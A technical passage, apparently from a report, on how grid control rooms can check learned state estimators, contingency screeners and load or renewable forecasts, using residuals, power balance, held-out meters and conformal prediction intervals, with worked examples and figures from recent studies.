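Suppose the third of the parallel lines is out of service, but the topology processor still shows it as connected. The meters correctly read 400, 40 and 0 MW. The estimator predicts about 40 MW on the third line, so the zero reading gets a normalised residual of about −40 and the program removes it. The remaining two readings fit perfectly, and the estimate shows 40 MW on the line that is out of service.

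The error then affects contingency analysis. If the low-impedance line failed, the program would split a supposed total of 480 MW equally between the other two lines, 240 MW each. In reality, only one line would remain, and it would carry all 440 MW. Because each line's limit is 300 MW, the program would not warn the System Operator of the overload.

More measurements can make such errors easier to find. PSERC (2002), a university research centre for power systems, explains that some breaker errors go undetected because the network model leaves out the details of each substation, so the estimator cannot use many of the measurements taken there. PSERC's project added those measurements to better detect wrong breaker positions.

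An incorrect network model can also stop the estimator from converging, even when the data are good. In the cases behind NERC's *External Model Data Causing State Estimator to Not Converge* (2018), a neighbouring network's layout had changed but the receiving organisations had not updated their models. Some restored convergence by removing data points, which NERC describes as "hopefully producing a quality solution". This may be reasonable in an emergency, but if staff remove correct readings to suit an outdated model, the estimator could converge on a wrong solution with no visible sign of failure. ReliabilityFirst's *Real time Assessments Joint FERC ERO Paper* (2021), from one of NERC's regional entities, lists telling a data problem from a model problem among the questions organisations should consider.

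### Wrong results from working programs

Conventional tools have also returned wrong or incomplete results in real control rooms. NERC published one such case in April 2022. An organisation had installed a new network model, and a software fault let its state estimator keep solving with power readings that had stopped updating. NERC calls the result a "questionable solution". The fault also affected contingency analysis.

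The formula for hidden errors suggests that this could happen if all the power readings freeze at the same moment. They would still be consistent with one another because they describe a state the grid was once in. Suppose the three parallel lines' meters freeze at 400, 40 and 40 MW and the true flows then rise to 500, 50 and 50 MW. The errors are −100, −10 and −10 MW, which is Hc with c = −10 MW, so the residuals are all zero even though every estimated flow is 20% too low.

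Hatch (2022), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, a PJM briefing, reports that the organisation responded by adding alerts that do not depend on residuals. They flag analogue measurements that have not updated for 15 minutes and digital ones that have not updated for an hour. The 15-minute limit is half the time allowed between Real-time Assessments. The vendor also supplied a workaround, and the organisation set up a test system that mimicked the live one to catch similar faults before installation.

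In another case in NERC's collection, staff working on a study outside the control room changed a list and accidentally disabled half of the contingencies in the live contingency analysis. The organisation discovered this only after its Reliability Coordinator called about a particular contingency. Comparing the number of active contingencies with the expected number would have revealed the problem, which convergence checks could not have detected.

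Engineers can identify many of a state estimator's weak points before any readings arrive, because H and R are enough to show which meters are critical, which pairs cannot be told apart and which meters have high leverage. A Transmission Operator could recalculate the list of these meters whenever a line opens or telemetry fails, and use it alongside the convergence and mismatch criteria that NERC suggests for R3. The list would not show whether a hidden error was present, and it would be unreliable if the network map were wrong. But staff could use it to choose which readings to confirm by other means, such as telephoning the substation.

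## What replaces those checks in a learned state estimator

A conventional state estimator produces convergence, observability and residual checks as it solves for the state. A learned estimator computes the state directly, without producing these checks. Engineers can rebuild several of them from its output, but the rebuilt checks do not always catch the same errors.

### Four ways to learn the mapping

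A graph neural network passes information along the lines of the grid. Kumar, Jhari and colleagues (2026), in *IP-GNO*, derive theirs from the Jacobi iteration, an old method for solving the network equations:

Vᵢ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (Iᵢ − Σ Yᵢⱼ Vⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) / Yᵢᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the voltage at bus i, Iᵢ is the current injected there, Yᵢⱼ describes the electrical connection between buses i and j, and the sum covers the neighbours of bus i. After k rounds, the value at a bus depends on information from buses up to k lines away. Kumar and colleagues replace the fixed formula with learned functions and always run eight rounds.

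A conventional solver would continue until the changes became small. For example, the iteration x ← 1 + ax, starting from x = 1 with a = 0.5, gives 1.996 after eight rounds, and the exact answer is 2. With a = 0.95, the exact answer is 20, but eight rounds give only 7.4. A stopping test would detect the problem, because the eighth round still changes x by 0.66, compared with 0.004 when a = 0.5. A network with a fixed number of layers has no such test. Training tunes the layers to give good answers after eight rounds, but only for grids like those in the training data.

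A physics-informed network is a neural network with an extra penalty for breaking physical laws during training. Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, minimise

Loss = λ₁d + λ₂p + λ₃c

where d is the error in the estimated voltages, p is the error in the currents those voltages imply, and c is the error in quantities that should stay constant, such as the voltage at a regulated bus. The weights λ add up to 1. On the 118-bus test grid, the best version had an average error about 83% lower than a plain neural network's. But the penalty applies only during training. In live operation, the network can still return voltages that conflict with the readings.

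Ding and colleagues instead put a solver inside the network. For each new set of readings, it solves a relaxed version of the estimation problem, which drops the condition that makes the equations hard to solve. This removes a common cause of non-convergence, but the relaxed solution may not match any real set of voltages. They measure the match with a ratio that equals 1 when it is exact. The ratio did not track the estimation error, which limits its use as a quality indicator. When they doubled the share of outliers on a 136-bus feeder and set every reading at 15% of the buses to zero, the mean squared error of the estimated state nearly quadrupled, while the ratio stayed at 0.9999.

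### A state from a table of past cases

Jolotia and Pareek's method, published in October 2026, requires no training on grid data. It uses a pretrained model that learned from artificial tables how columns relate to one another. The model receives the current readings and a table in which each row holds the readings from a past moment and the state that a conventional estimator computed from them. It predicts the current state without any change to its coefficients. Its outputs are the voltage magnitude at each bus and the angle difference across each line, and a least-squares step turns the differences into angles.

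The main tests used simulated loads on 30- and 118-bus transmission grids and a 33-bus feeder, with 500 past cases per table. When every meter worked, the method's voltage errors were 0.69 to 1.05 times those of a conventional estimator, but its angle errors were 1.46 to 2.03 times as large.

Jolotia and Pareek then removed meters at random. On the two transmission grids, the conventional estimator solved all 100 test cases with at least 75% of the readings and none with 50% or fewer. The tabular method returned a full state every time, even with 5% of the readings. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the current readings and reports each bus's average over the table. The tabular method's errors were 11 to 57 times smaller than the baseline's with full metering, but only 1.3 to 4.0 times smaller with 5% of the readings. In a separate test, they removed all the meters at up to eight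 of the best-connected buses, and the angle error grew at most 4.4-fold.

The tabular method was also less affected by bad data. In the test with bad readings at six buses, its angle error rose to between 1.8 and 5.0 times its normal value, while the conventional estimator's rose to as much as 12.7 times. The tables contained no bad data in this test, but a real archive might contain some. Four conventional variants, most of them designed to resist bad data, solved at most one case in 100. Another, which minimises absolute instead of squared residuals, solved nearly all of them and beat the tabular method at one of the four levels of bad data.

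Jolotia and Pareek also compared the method with DSS², a graph neural network, on the two feeders for which its developers had published data. The tabular method had lower voltage errors on both. However, because the conventional estimator had converged on only 227 of the 500 past cases, the tables in this comparison held true states, which would not be available in a control room.

Much of the method's accuracy seems to come from the history rather than the model. Ridge regression, a far simpler statistical method, used the same 500 rows and had at most 1.6 times the pretrained model's voltage error, with lower angle errors on the two smaller grids. The pretrained model had a clear advantage when the history was short. With 50 rows on the 118-bus grid, ridge regression's voltage error was 4.3 times the pretrained model's, and its angle error was 7.3 times as large.

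### A full answer from too few readings

Suppose a metered line delivers 100 MW to a substation that supplies towns X and Y over two lines whose meters have failed. X has usually taken 60 MW and Y 40 MW. The one remaining reading fixes only the total, so G has no inverse and a conventional estimator cannot compute the split. A learned estimator returns 60 and 40. On an ordinary day, this is much more useful than a blank display. But if a factory in X has shut down and one in Y has started up, the real split could be 30 and 70. If the line to Y has a limit of 50 MW, the estimate hides an overload.

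Continued output is therefore useful, since the estimate may be the best available guess, but the display does not show that the flow to Y is now inferred rather than measured.

Engineers can correct this with a check on H that does not involve the learned model. They look for changes d in the state for which Hd = 0, meaning that no working meter's reading would change. In the example, H = (1, 1) and d = (1, −1), or 1 MW more for X and 1 MW less for Y. This change leaves the total the same, so the reading determines the total. It alters both line flows, so the display should mark those flows as inferred. The check needs only the network map and a list of working meters.

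Some learned estimators always rely on inference. The graph network that Moshtagh and colleagues tested receives data from too few PMUs to determine the state, yet its average angle error on the 118-bus grid was 0.027°, compared with 0.306° for a conventional estimator using ordinary telemetry. The conventional estimator was given much noisier readings, however. The result shows how well past patterns can fill gaps in simulated data, but not how the estimator would perform on a day when demand departed from those patterns, as in towns X and Y.

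### Recomputing the residuals

Engineers can calculate residuals for a state from any source. The calculation needs no iteration, and its cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of buses, so it adds very little time. In the linear case, the weighted sum of squared residuals for a state x is

J(x) = J(x̂) + (x − x̂)ᵀ G (x − x̂)

where x̂ is the conventional estimate. For the three meters that read 100, 101 and 109 MW, x̂ was 103.3 MW, J(x̂) was 48.7 and G was 3. Suppose the true flow is 100 MW and a learned estimator returns exactly that. Its J is 48.7 + 3 × 3.33² = 82, which is worse than the score of the wrong answer. J measures how far a state is from the conventional estimate, which is not always the same as how far it is from the truth.

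Recomputed residuals can reveal a learned state that doesn't fit the readings, as might happen with an unfamiliar input. Like a conventional estimator's residuals, they don't reveal errors of the form Hc. They also don't reveal wrong inferred values. Where Hd = 0, Gd is also 0, so J is the same for every split between towns X and Y that adds up to 100 MW.

The usual chi-square limit doesn't apply to a learned estimator either. It is meant for the smallest possible J, which has m − n degrees of freedom, whereas J for the true state has m. A learned estimator does not minimise J exactly, so engineers would have to set a limit from its scores on normal past data.

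Low residuals do not always mean that an estimated state is close to the real one, although Ding and colleagues treat them as a sign of this. In their test on a nine-bus grid, their network with a built-in solver had a residual score of 0.000002, compared with 0.17 for a plain neural network, but the mean squared error of its state estimate was about 40 times larger than the plain network's. The readings contained noise and outliers, so even the true state would not have fitted them closely.

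How useful the check is also depends on the tool's normal residuals. In another test, Ding and colleagues set every reading at 15% of the buses to zero, as if the substations' communications had failed. The results for a 33-bus feeder were:

| | Mean squared error of the state | Residual score |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a built-in solver | 0.0023 → 0.035 (15 times) | 0.00013 → 0.024 (about 180 times) |
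| Physics-informed network | 0.0007 → 0.038 (54 times) | 0.099 → 0.147 (1.5 times) |

A limit on residuals would easily have caught the first failure. The physics-informed network had such high residuals on ordinary data that a 54-fold rise in its error barely stood out. In a test where readings were missing rather than false, its error on the same feeder rose about sevenfold while its residual score fell by almost a third.

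### Testing power balance

Power flowing into a bus must equal power flowing out, after allowing for generation and demand there. Checking this balance is informative only where engineers know the correct generation and demand from another source. If they calculate generation and demand from the voltages being tested, any full set of voltages passes.

The best places to check power balance are buses with no generator or customer. If a learned state implies 410 MW flowing into such a bus and 395 MW flowing out, 15 MW is unaccounted for and the state is wrong. This check works even when the bus has no working meter. Elsewhere, generators' known capacities provide weaker limits. The check is about as quick as recomputing the residuals, but it misses the error in towns X and Y because 60 + 40 and 30 + 70 both equal 100. It can also give a false result if the network map is wrong.

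### Consistent readings from a false state

A grid obeys the network equations, so an estimated state that violates them by more than measurement error can explain must be wrong. But the equations also allow many states that the grid is not in, so satisfying them does not prove that an estimate is correct.

In April 2026, Falas, Asprou and colleagues tested this problem on the 118-bus grid (*Learning Without Adversarial Training*). They trained physics-informed networks on 14,822 cases without manipulated data, then gave them falsified inputs that still satisfied the equations within normal tolerances. Each test distorted the state in one of three zones of 10 to 16 buses. A stricter version also required the residual at each bus to stay close to its usual value.

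One network used fixed weights for its data and physics penalties. Another adjusted the weights during training by minimising ½e⁻²ˢL + s for each penalty L, where s is a learned number. At the minimum, e²ˢ = L and the penalty's weight is 1/(2L), so no penalty dominates just because its values are large. Falas and colleagues also limited s and discouraged too low a weight on physics.

| Average error in voltage and angle | Residuals within normal limits | Residuals close to their usual values |
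|---|---|---|
| Adjusted weights | 0.0040 | 0.0068 |
| Fixed weights | 0.0064 | 0.0176 |

Adjusting the weights reduced the error by 55% overall. But both networks did worse on the stricter test, so the inputs that would have looked most normal to a residual check caused larger errors on average. The effect varied by zone; with adjusted weights, the error almost quadrupled in one and fell slightly in another. These figures are averages over all 118 buses, so errors within the affected zones could be much larger. The study did not test a conventional estimator, so it cannot show whether a learned one is safer against such inputs.

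Inconsistent errors are easier to resist. In the 2025 study, Falas and colleagues changed the power readings at a single bus by 10% to 30%. The physics-informed network's average error across the 118-bus grid was up to 76% lower than a plain neural network's.

A learned estimator may also resist bad readings because it largely ignores its inputs. Kumar and colleagues added noise of up to 30% to their model's load inputs, and its error rose by less than 1%. They point out that the model might be insensitive to those inputs. An estimator that largely ignored its readings would also fail to respond to real changes in demand. Engineers can test for this by changing one input and comparing the model's response with the one the network equations predict.

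### Running a conventional estimator in parallel

Running a conventional estimator alongside the learned one restores the convergence, observability and residual tests. A large difference between the two estimates shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Jolotia and Pareek's results suggest that the learned estimate may be better when several meters are faulty, while the conventional one is probably more reliable when good meters report conditions missing from the learned estimator's training data.

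The two estimators can also agree on a wrong state because they share telemetry and often a network map. The tabular method also depends on the conventional estimator's past results, which fill its table. If a wrong line impedance has biased those results for months, the tabular method will probably reproduce the bias.

The time cost depends on the grid and the software:

| Time per estimate | Learned | Conventional |
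|---|---|---|
| Moshtagh and colleagues, 2,000 buses | 0.019 s | 133 s |
| Ding and colleagues, 1,354 buses | 0.35 s | 3.6 s |
| Jolotia and Pareek, 118 buses | 2.4–3.9 s | 0.81 s |

Even a conventional estimator run of 133 seconds fits easily within the 30 minutes allowed for a Real-time Assessment. That is far too slow to check every result from a learned estimator that updates many times a second, but a control room could compare the two estimators every few minutes. The comparison would stop whenever the conventional estimator failed to converge, so staff would need to see that the learned result was no longer being checked.

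Engineers can also combine the two. *Data-Driven Learning-Based Optimization for Distribution System State Estimation* (2018) used a neural network's output as the starting guess for a conventional solver. The paper found that after major switching, a simple starting guess based on PMU readings worked better than the learned one. But a poor guess is less dangerous here, because the solver still has a stopping test and usually either corrects the guess or fails visibly. The solver does take longer than the neural network alone.

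### Holding some meters back

A meter can serve as an independent check if the learned estimator does not receive its reading. If the line to town Y had a working meter that engineers had kept out of the model's inputs, its 70 MW reading would expose the error in the model's 40 MW estimate.

This check can find errors that conventional residuals cannot. Suppose line A's frozen meter reads 340 MW when the true flow is 400 MW, and the reading is a critical measurement, so its conventional residual is zero. A learned estimator run without that reading might predict 395 MW from demand and flows elsewhere, with a typical error of 15 MW. The 55 MW gap between the prediction and the reading is almost four times that error. The same gap could appear if the meter were right and the grid were in an unusual state, so staff should investigate before rejecting the reading.

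Permanently leaving meters out makes the estimate less accurate, so engineers can divide the meters into ten groups and run the estimator ten times, leaving out a different group each time. The ten runs would take about 9 milliseconds with Moshtagh and colleagues' estimator on the 118-bus grid and 24 to 39 seconds with the tabular method. A plain neural network cannot do this unless its training included missing inputs. Meters that share an instrument transformer should be in the same group, because otherwise one faulty reading could appear to confirm another. The check still misses errors in places without meters.

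### When the grid's layout changes

A grid's layout changes routinely. Moshtagh and colleagues examined 360 snapshots taken over six months from a utility in the eastern United States and found that the number of lines and transformers in service changed by about two on average from one snapshot to the next. Kumar and colleagues warn that if a graph network has learned only one layout, a single switching action "can silently invalidate the model".

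Kumar and colleagues tested an extreme case by training their model on a 33-bus feeder and applying it to four other feeders without retraining. Its voltage errors were 8.7 to 41.1 times those of versions trained on each feeder. On the largest feeder, a rival graph network had an average error of 13.7 times the nominal voltage, which any range check would catch. In the example they plotted for that feeder, their own model's voltages were too low by 3% to 4% of nominal along most of its length. Those voltages look plausible, so the more accurate model's errors would be harder to catch. They recommend using such output only for screening or as a starting guess.

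Recomputed residuals are useful here if the network map is up to date. Suppose line B opens and the flow on line A rises from 400 to 520 MW, but a learned estimator still returns the old voltages. Those voltages imply 400 MW on line A, so the residual on A is 120 MW. If the map still shows B as closed, the residual on B is a second warning, because the meter there reads zero while the old voltages imply 300 MW.

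Retraining can restore accuracy, but it takes time. *Bayesian Distribution System State Estimation with Flow Matching* (2026) compared neural networks trained on a feeder's original layout with ones retrained for seven new layouts. The original neural networks were about as accurate as the retrained ones when they used only the power entering the feeder, but did worse in 27 of 28 comparisons when they used voltage readings. Retraining took 52 to 59 seconds. The paper's own method keeps what it learns about demand separate from the equations for the electrical network, so engineers can keep the learned part and rebuild the equations in 0.4 to 1.8 seconds.

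Retraining also needs a trigger. *Adaptive State Estimation Under Topological Uncertainty in Unobservable Primary Distribution Systems* (2026) uses a neural network to identify which of 84 possible layouts a 240-node system is in. When the identified layout changes, the program retrains the estimator on 3,600 simulated cases, a tenth of the original number. If the neural network misses the change, retraining doesn't start and the old estimator keeps running. Moshtagh and colleagues raise a similar concern about running two neural networks in series, since errors in the first affect the second.

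Jolotia and Pareek's method avoids retraining but needs past cases from the new layout. With 500 cases per layout, its average voltage error stayed between 0.0036% and 0.0042% on three sets of feeder layouts. TAPINE, the learned estimator whose errors had grown 19-fold and 35-fold on new layouts, did worse on two of the three sets even after retraining. At one case per minute, collecting 500 would take more than eight hours. In other tests, most of the gain in accuracy came from the first 100 cases, which would take an hour and 40 minutes to collect. Even that may be too long, because more than half of the line configurations in the Slovenian records appeared only once. Simulation could supply the cases sooner, but they would depend on the network map being correct.

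Moshtagh and colleagues' graph network receives the layout as an input. When they opened as many as three heavily loaded lines on the 118-bus grid, the graph network's errors stayed fairly low without retraining, while a plain neural network's rose sharply. They also prove a limit on how far the estimate can move when the layout changes, but this does not limit the estimate's error. A model that always returned the same state would satisfy the limit, yet its estimate would be wrong if opening a line changed the true voltages a great deal.

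### Missed violations in contingency screening

A learned contingency screener also returns a result for every case. A conventional solver sometimes fails to converge on a contingency because the grid would have no stable operating point after it, so the failure can be a warning of voltage collapse. If the screener returns an ordinary loading for the same case, operators don't get that warning.

A missed violation is the dangerous error, since a false alarm only adds a solver run. Engineers can reduce missed violations by setting the threshold for sending cases to the solver well below the loading limit. Suppose a contingency would load a line to 102% of its limit, and the screener's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the solver receives only cases predicted above 100%, the chance of missing this violation is about 31%. Lowering the threshold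 to 95% cuts that chance to 4%, and lowering it to 90% cuts it to about 0.1%. These figures would be too low if the errors grew after a change in layout, when new violations are also more likely.

Running random samples of the rejected contingencies through the solver is a slow way to find missed violations. If the screener rejects 1,900 contingencies, a random sample of 100 has a 5% chance of including a particular missed violation. Drawing a fresh random sample at each assessment would raise that chance to 64% after 19 assessments, or nine and a half hours. Checking a different 100 each time would cover all 1,900 in the same period. Control rooms could check the contingencies closest to the threshold more often. Even a full check would depend on the accuracy of the state estimate. If the estimator put the flow to town Y at 40 MW when it was really 70 MW, the solver would start every contingency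 from the wrong flow.

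## Quality indicators for learned forecasts

Engineers cannot check a demand forecast against measured demand until the time it predicts. They can check a state estimate within seconds by comparing the flows it implies with meter readings from the same moment, and they can run a doubtful contingency through a slower solver. A control room that receives a forecast at 14:00 for demand at 16:00 has to judge it on indirect evidence for two hours, and may have to start a generator before it can measure the actual demand.

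### Evidence before and after the forecast hour

Some indicators are available as soon as the model issues its forecast. Others come from comparing earlier forecasts with what happened.

| Indicator | Available | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval width | With the forecast | ±900 MW today, ±400 MW on most days | A change that does not affect the width |
| Ensemble disagreement | With the forecast | Five models range from 19,200 to 20,900 MW | An error that all the models share |
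| Gap from a simple benchmark | With the forecast | Model 20,000 MW, same hour last week 18,700 MW | Conditions new to both |
| Recent error | After the hour | Average of 350 MW over the past day, usually 200 MW | A change that has just begun |
| Coverage | After many hours | 80 of the last 100 outcomes fell inside 90% intervals | Which hours are unreliable |
| Drift | After days or weeks | Forecasts 150 MW too low on average for three weeks | A sudden change |

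The first two indicators may take little work to produce. ERCOT's forecasts of battery charge and large flexible loads average seven models, so the spread among the seven is already available. ERCOT also lists a more ambitious possible use of machine learning, a tool that would recognise weather in which forecasts of net load (demand minus wind and solar output) tend to go wrong and give operators a risk assessment. The tool would need past examples of that weather.

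A benchmark can be as simple as persistence, which repeats the latest observed value and adds a range taken from its past errors. Yao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers*, compared persistence with a model built from decision trees, using 2021 measurements of the power drawn by a 448-processor AI cluster. For forecasts up to 24 hours ahead, persistence did better, scoring 1.61 kW against the model's 1.75 kW on a measure that falls as the forecast puts more probability near the outcome. A control room that found the same over the past month would have good reason to stop relying on the learned model.

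Errors in a forecast's first values can also be an early sign that its later values are wrong. Suppose a forecast issued at 14:00 covers 14:05 to 16:00 in five-minute steps. Staff can check the first three values by 14:15, and if all three are 1,000 MW too high, the value for 16:00 is suspect too. With hourly steps, checking three values would take three hours.

### Calibration and sharpness

Prediction intervals are calibrated if they contain the outcome at their stated rate, so 90% intervals should contain about 90 of every 100 outcomes. Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are. An interval from zero to the system's highest possible demand would always contain the outcome but would be too wide to be useful to the System Operator.

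Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, tested six forecasting methods at two British wind farms. At the 12.3 MW Kelmarsh farm, the day-ahead intervals from persistence and from a model built from decision trees both covered 90% of outcomes after a correction for past errors. But the persistence intervals were 13.7 MW wide on average, more than the farm's whole range of output, while the tree model's were 5.0 MW wide, so only the tree model was of much use even though both methods were calibrated.

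The Winkler score combines the two properties. For an interval from l to u with a target miss rate α, it is

W = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of the outcome outside the interval)

and lower is better. With α = 0.1, each megawatt outside the interval costs as much as 20 MW of width. Suppose that over 100 hours, one forecast is wrong by 1,500 MW and the rest are wrong by less than 400 MW. Intervals of ±400 MW would score 800 in the ordinary hours and 800 + 20 × 1,100 = 22,800 in the bad one, an average of 1,020. Intervals of ±1,500 MW would contain every outcome and score 3,000. The score strongly favours the narrow intervals, although the hour they miss may be the only one that threatens the grid. Somers makes a related point about money: the score treats misses of equal size alike, whereas their cost depends on their direction and the state of the system.

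### From 99 past errors to an interval

Many learned models produce their own intervals, which often cover too few or too many outcomes. Split conformal prediction instead builds an interval from the model's past errors. It works with any model and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Gibbs and Candès (2021) set out the argument for the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, using only the ranks of the errors.

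Engineers take 99 past cases that they did not use for training and sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest. The next forecast will add a hundredth error. Suppose the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside, so the probability that it ranks 90th or lower is 90/100. In exactly those cases, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 earlier errors. For n past errors and a target miss rate α, the same argument gives

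P(new error ≤ chosen past error) = ⌈n(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and the chosen past error is the one with rank ⌈n(1 − α)⌉. If the 90th smallest error is 400 MW, a forecast of 20,000 MW gets an interval from 19,600 to 20,400 MW.

The argument holds even for a poor model, which gets a wide interval. But the errors must come from cases outside the training data, because a model fits its training cases unusually well. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of power outages caused by weather, tried adding errors from the training data. The correction to its intervals shrank from 0.181 to 0.042 on the study's logarithmic scale of severity, which made every interval too narrow.

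The 90% is an average over possible samples of past errors and over all kinds of hours. If errors are independent, the true coverage of an interval set from 99 past errors has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so one control room's interval might cover 87% and another's 93%. If 5% of hours are stormy, an interval that covers only 48% of those and 92.2% of the rest still meets the guarantee, because 0.05 × 48 + 0.95 × 92.2 ≈ 90%.

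The guarantee does not hold for a new kind of event. Suppose a group of large customers suddenly disconnects and demand falls by 1,500 MW, to 18,500 MW. None of the model's inputs could have signalled the loss, so its forecast stays at 20,000 MW. The interval stays at ±400 MW because the 99 errors used to set it all predate the event. Actual demand is now 1,100 MW below the interval's lower end, but the interval on the display is no wider than on a quiet night.

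### Letting the width follow the ensemble

An interval of constant width is too wide on easy days and too narrow on hard ones. Gangwar, Bains and Brahma (2026), in *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting*, therefore let disagreement within an ensemble set the width. They train seven models on different random samples of the same data and compute the standard deviation σ of their forecasts. Each past error is divided by the σ of its own forecast before sorting. In a simplified version with equal upper and lower limits, the new interval is

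forecast ± q × max(σ, σ_min)

where q is the chosen scaled error. If q is 2.5, a σ of 160 MW gives ±400 MW and a σ of 360 MW gives ±900 MW. The minimum σ_min prevents the interval from shrinking to almost nothing when the models happen to agree.

Gangwar and colleagues calibrate upward and downward errors separately, since these often differ in size. Their intervals contained close to the stated share of outcomes at four sites, from Phoenix to Cape Town, for forecasts one to twelve hours ahead. The tests used sunlight and wind speed from a reconstructed weather record, so they did not include turbine outages or other equipment problems that make power output harder to predict.

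Scaling does not solve the problem of the 1,500 MW loss. If none of the seven models receives information about the loss, all seven still forecast about 20,000 MW, so σ stays low and the interval stays narrow.

### Widening the interval after misses

Gibbs and Candès developed a way to adjust the interval as outcomes arrive. They replace the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ, and update it after each outcome:

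αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), and γ is the step size. With a target of α = 0.1 and a step of 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which matches the 10% target miss rate. Lowering αₜ widens the interval because its width is then based on a larger past error.

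Suppose the forecast keeps missing by 1,500 MW and the original 99 errors stay in use, with a largest error of 700 MW:

| Misses in a row | αₜ | Past error that sets the interval | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 90th smallest | 400 MW |
| 6 | 0.046 | 95th smallest | 480 MW |
| 11 | 0.001 | Largest | 700 MW |
| 12 | −0.008 | None is large enough | Unbounded |

Twelve misses take one hour at five-minute steps and twelve hours at hourly steps. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the interval would become unbounded after 23 misses, which take nearly two hours at five-minute steps and nearly a day at hourly steps. Some versions of the method use a slightly stricter rank, and with these the interval in the example above would become unbounded after 11 misses.

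An unbounded interval is useless for planning, but staff can see that something is wrong, much as they can when a state estimator does not converge. The twelve intervals before it are more dangerous because they look reasonable, yet none of them contains the actual value.

Replacing the oldest errors with the newest speeds up the response. With a fixed α, the half-width would reach about 1,500 MW after ten misses, when ten of the 99 errors are large. With the two methods combined, it would reach that width after only six misses, or 30 minutes at five-minute steps. A short-range model that uses recent demand as an input might correct its forecast sooner than that. Day-ahead forecasts benefit more slowly, because today's misses can only widen tomorrow's intervals. Somers compared several adaptive rules with a simpler one that uses up to 1,000 recent errors. Even when he picked the best adaptive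 rule in hindsight, its Winkler score was on average 3.5% better than the simpler rule's at 30 minutes ahead, 1.2% better at three hours and 1.0% worse at 24 hours.

### What the long-run guarantee promises

Gibbs and Candès prove that their update brings the miss rate to its target in the long run, whatever happens to the data. After T forecasts, the gap between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

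(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

where α₁ is the starting value. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this is 91/T. To guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 9,100 forecasts, about a month at five-minute steps and more than a year at hourly steps. For a single day of five-minute forecasts, the formula would allow a miss rate of up to 42%.

Li (2026), in *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, distinguishes two needs that people can confuse when they rely on this guarantee. An auditor who reviews a finished quarter wants 10% of its outcomes to have fallen outside their intervals. A dispatcher wants the next interval to have a 90% chance of containing the next outcome, and a System Operator needs the same. For example, intervals that are unbounded for nine hours out of every ten and have zero width in the tenth would satisfy the auditor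 but be worthless to the dispatcher.

Tests on real data show milder versions of this problem. At Kelmarsh, the adaptive update with a large step of 0.05 kept day-ahead coverage at 90% for the tree model, but the intervals were 73% wider than under the simpler rule. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compared six methods on half-hourly demand in New South Wales. All six covered between 92.7% and 95% of outcomes, but their longest runs of misses ranged from one to seven, the latter lasting three and a half hours. One method with a longest run of six had an infinite average width because at least one of its intervals was unbounded. The longest recent run of misses is easy to compute and gives operators information that average coverage does not.

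### How much data a coverage check needs

Measuring coverage afterwards is the most direct test of calibration, but forecast errors cluster. If demand exceeds the forecast at 15:00, it will probably exceed it at 16:00 too, so a hundred consecutive hours contain much less information than a hundred independent ones.

*Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) measured the effect of clustering on a coverage test of day-ahead demand forecasts for ISO New England, the region's grid operator. Errors from 2024, corrected for time of day and season, gave a 90% interval of ±549 MW. In 2025, about 91.2% of hourly demand values fell inside it. If clustering is ignored, a calibrated interval should contain between 89.1% and 90.9% of values in 95% of such years, so a standard test would indicate that the interval was too wide. Allowing for clustering widens the range to between 84.4% and 93.5%, so the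 2025 result is consistent with a calibrated interval.

A control room that used the standard test would therefore raise many false alarms about its forecasts. But with the wider range, a forecast that covered only 85% of outcomes for a whole year could pass as calibrated. Coverage is therefore best suited to detecting large failures. A good annual average could also hide a bad month, or a day-ahead forecast much less reliable than the hour-ahead one, so coverage is more useful when staff break it down. At least one software package, *conformalForecast* (2026), reports it over rolling windows and for each lead time.

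### Coverage in high winds and storms

Somers's wind-farm results show that good average coverage can hide failures in the conditions that matter most. After correction, all six methods covered close to 90% of day-ahead outcomes, but several covered too many outcomes in low winds and too few in high winds. Somers then sorted past errors into three groups by forecast wind speed and set a separate interval for each group. Coverage in forecast high winds rose to between 87% and 92% for every method, and the intervals became 2–4% narrower on average.

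This remedy depends on the weather forecast. In 16% of the periods when the wind was high, the weather model had predicted only moderate wind. Coverage in those periods fell to about 55%, with or without the correction, because the method was using errors from the wrong group. In high winds, most of the energy outside the intervals was above the upper limit, so the farms produced more than expected. A surplus is usually easier to manage than a shortage, since wind farms can reduce their output. Somers contrasts this surplus with 8 January 2025, when a shortfall in forecast wind helped push British electricity prices to £2,900 per megawatt-hour and contributed to a balancing cost of £21 million in one day. He does not link that shortfall to a learned model.

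The study of weather-related outages found a similar gap. Its 90% intervals covered 86.1% of all events but only 47.6% of those caused by tropical cyclones. According to the study, a year with three major landfalls is not exchangeable with a year that has none. Calibrating each type of hazard separately raised coverage to 79.2% for tropical cyclones and from 58.4% to 83.8% for floods, both still below 90%, and made the intervals 11% wider on average.

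Wind forecasts are also weak during ramps, when output rises or falls quickly. *Hybrid Semantic Context-Enhanced Ensemble Learning for Wind Power Ramp-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports coverage for ramps separately, because good coverage over a whole test set does not guarantee good coverage during ramps. The weather inputs may have the same weakness. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) found that the raw ranges from learned weather models could be less reliable for extreme conditions than for typical ones. A load or wind model that uses those ranges uncorrected would have the same problem.

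### Time-series foundation models

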